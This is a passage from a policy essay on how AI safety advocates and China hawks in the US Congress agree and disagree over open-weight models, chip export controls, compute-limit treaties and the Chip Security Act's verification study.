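A safety advocate might conclude that nobody should publish the weights of a model that capable, but Moolenaar and Garbarino want an American open-weight programme. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative", because companies choose Chinese models for their price and flexibility and have no competitive American substitute. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and require a list of the AI components in a product, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

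Others besides the two chairmen support an American open-weight programme. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports a similar appeal from two senior House Republicans. Smalley also quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who fears what will happen if America does not compete seriously in cheap open models. The foundation's lobbying affiliate supported the Chip Security Act alongside safety groups.

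An American model would avoid some of the dangers in the chairmen's report, because it would not make companies dependent on Beijing and the government could examine its developer more easily. The chairmen could also argue that withholding American weights achieves little once a Chinese company has published equally dangerous ones. That is a good argument for releasing models no stronger than those already available, but a much weaker one for an American programme that tries to lead the market, since each release would then put new abilities within reach of anyone who could afford to remove the safeguards.

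The two camps could still agree on some of these measures. Keeping poorly understood models out of power stations is sensible whatever country the models come from, and a list of AI components would help companies find a flawed American model as well as a Chinese one. A requirement to test every highly capable model before its developer published the weights would probably end the agreement, because it would also slow the release of American alternatives to Chinese models.

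### Joint research and a negotiated limit

Hawley's Decoupling Act would punish Americans for doing AI research with Chinese institutions, with no exception for safety. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests a different arrangement, in which government and RAND handle continued chip controls while separate groups, such as METR (an American non-profit that tests AI models) and Concordia AI (a Beijing safety organisation), work with Chinese researchers. Those researchers would then have less reason to distrust the people they meet. This makes sense, but Hawley's bill would make much of the American side of that work illegal.

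The essay also proposes blocking chip sales while letting Chinese companies rent a good deal of computing power through the cloud, with checks for dangerous uses. Renting has a safety advantage, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer but a seller can't take back a chip. The US government moved in the opposite direction with its November 2026 rule on rented chips. A hawk would see little difference between a Chinese army contractor that owns its chips and one that rents them.

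The two camps would probably disagree even more about a treaty. At the March conference Banks said China would "lie, steal, and cheat", and someone who believes this has little reason to trust a Chinese promise. Steve Bannon, who wants to ban superintelligence, would still quarantine China first. Better verification could address part of their objection, but the terms of a limit would also be a problem.

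Suppose both governments agreed to a maximum size for training a model. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American developers could reach the maximum in one month, Chinese developers using the same share of their chips would need about nine. After that, neither country could train a larger model, so most of the American advantage in training would disappear. A safety advocate could accept this result if the maximum was low enough to prevent a disaster, but a hawk would see it as giving up what the export controls had achieved.

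A freeze on each country's total compute would instead preserve the nine-to-one ratio. Some hawks might support that, but Beijing has strong reasons to refuse it.

### Have hawks set the agenda?

Critics say safety advocates have helped hawks pass an agenda about China while the advocates' own concerns disappeared. The critics are largely right about the public arguments for chip bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) did not mention loss of control in its letter on the GAIN AI Act, nor did the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in its case for the Chip Security Act. When ARI praised the 2027 defence package, it cited America's competitive edge.

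Safety advocates still emphasize loss of control when they talk about American companies. It was the reason for Amodei's slowdown plan in September 2026, and that month Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked the Senate for mandatory tests at a hearing on rogue AI agents. Safety advocates therefore choose their arguments to fit each measure, as lobbyists ordinarily do. But members of Congress who hear only their arguments about chips may come to see safety groups as another kind of China hawk.

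Some hawks have adopted part of the safety advocates' concern. Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi listed self-improving AI among the dangers in their 2025 security bill. At a hearing of their committee that June, Krishnamoorthi warned about uncontrolled AI from either country and said he was working on a bill to make advanced AI follow human values and laws. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican on the same committee, later joined Ted Lieu on the kill-switch bill. The defence law of December 2025 created a Pentagon committee to plan for artificial general intelligence.

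Hawks who backed a safety rule in return for help with a chip bill are harder to find. Hawley's testing bill comes from his distrust of technology companies, and he would probably have written it without the alliance. Warren promised at the December hearing to fight for limits on AI development, but she wanted to regulate big technology companies long before she worked with Banks. Cotton, Banks and Brian Mast each sponsored a major chip bill, and none of those bills contains a safety rule for frontier developers.

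One likely reason is that safety groups have had little to bargain with. The hawks already had the committee chairs, and by 2022 they had a policy of restricting China's access to chips, which did not depend on safety groups. They gained experts and some useful endorsements from the alliance, but they could probably have found others. Mast could easily have ignored a safety group that threatened to withdraw its support unless he added rules for American companies.

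This also weakens the charge that safety advocates gave up control of the agenda, because they never controlled the agenda on chips. They have kept a separate agenda on other issues. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and safety groups fought federal attempts to override such state laws. Safety advocates may have devoted too much time and credibility to China, but nobody has published a count that would settle the question.

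### Does it matter why they agree?

Defenders of the alliance reply that a coalition only has to agree on the measure. A bill that makes catastrophe less likely does so whatever its supporters believe, and a movement with few votes can't be choosy about allies. This is a good reason to support a finished bill, but a weaker one while its text is still being decided, as the Chip Security Act shows.

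The May 2025 text included a study of ways to check what a chip is computing. A treaty on training would need such checks, but officials hunting smugglers would not. The drafters had removed the study by July, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a later version of the text.

No public record shows who asked for the study to be cut. The chip industry is an obvious suspect because it disliked extra security features. But the hawks had no strong reason to defend the study, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund didn't give them one in its public case for the bill, which was about missiles, surveillance and smuggling. A member of Congress who relied on that case would not have known that the study mattered.

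Safety advocates are probably better off with the weaker bill than with none, since location checks are a start and little suggests that Congress would have passed a bill designed for treaties. The committee's version also kept a general study of later improvements to chip security. Commerce officials could use that study to look at workload checks, but only if someone persuaded them to.
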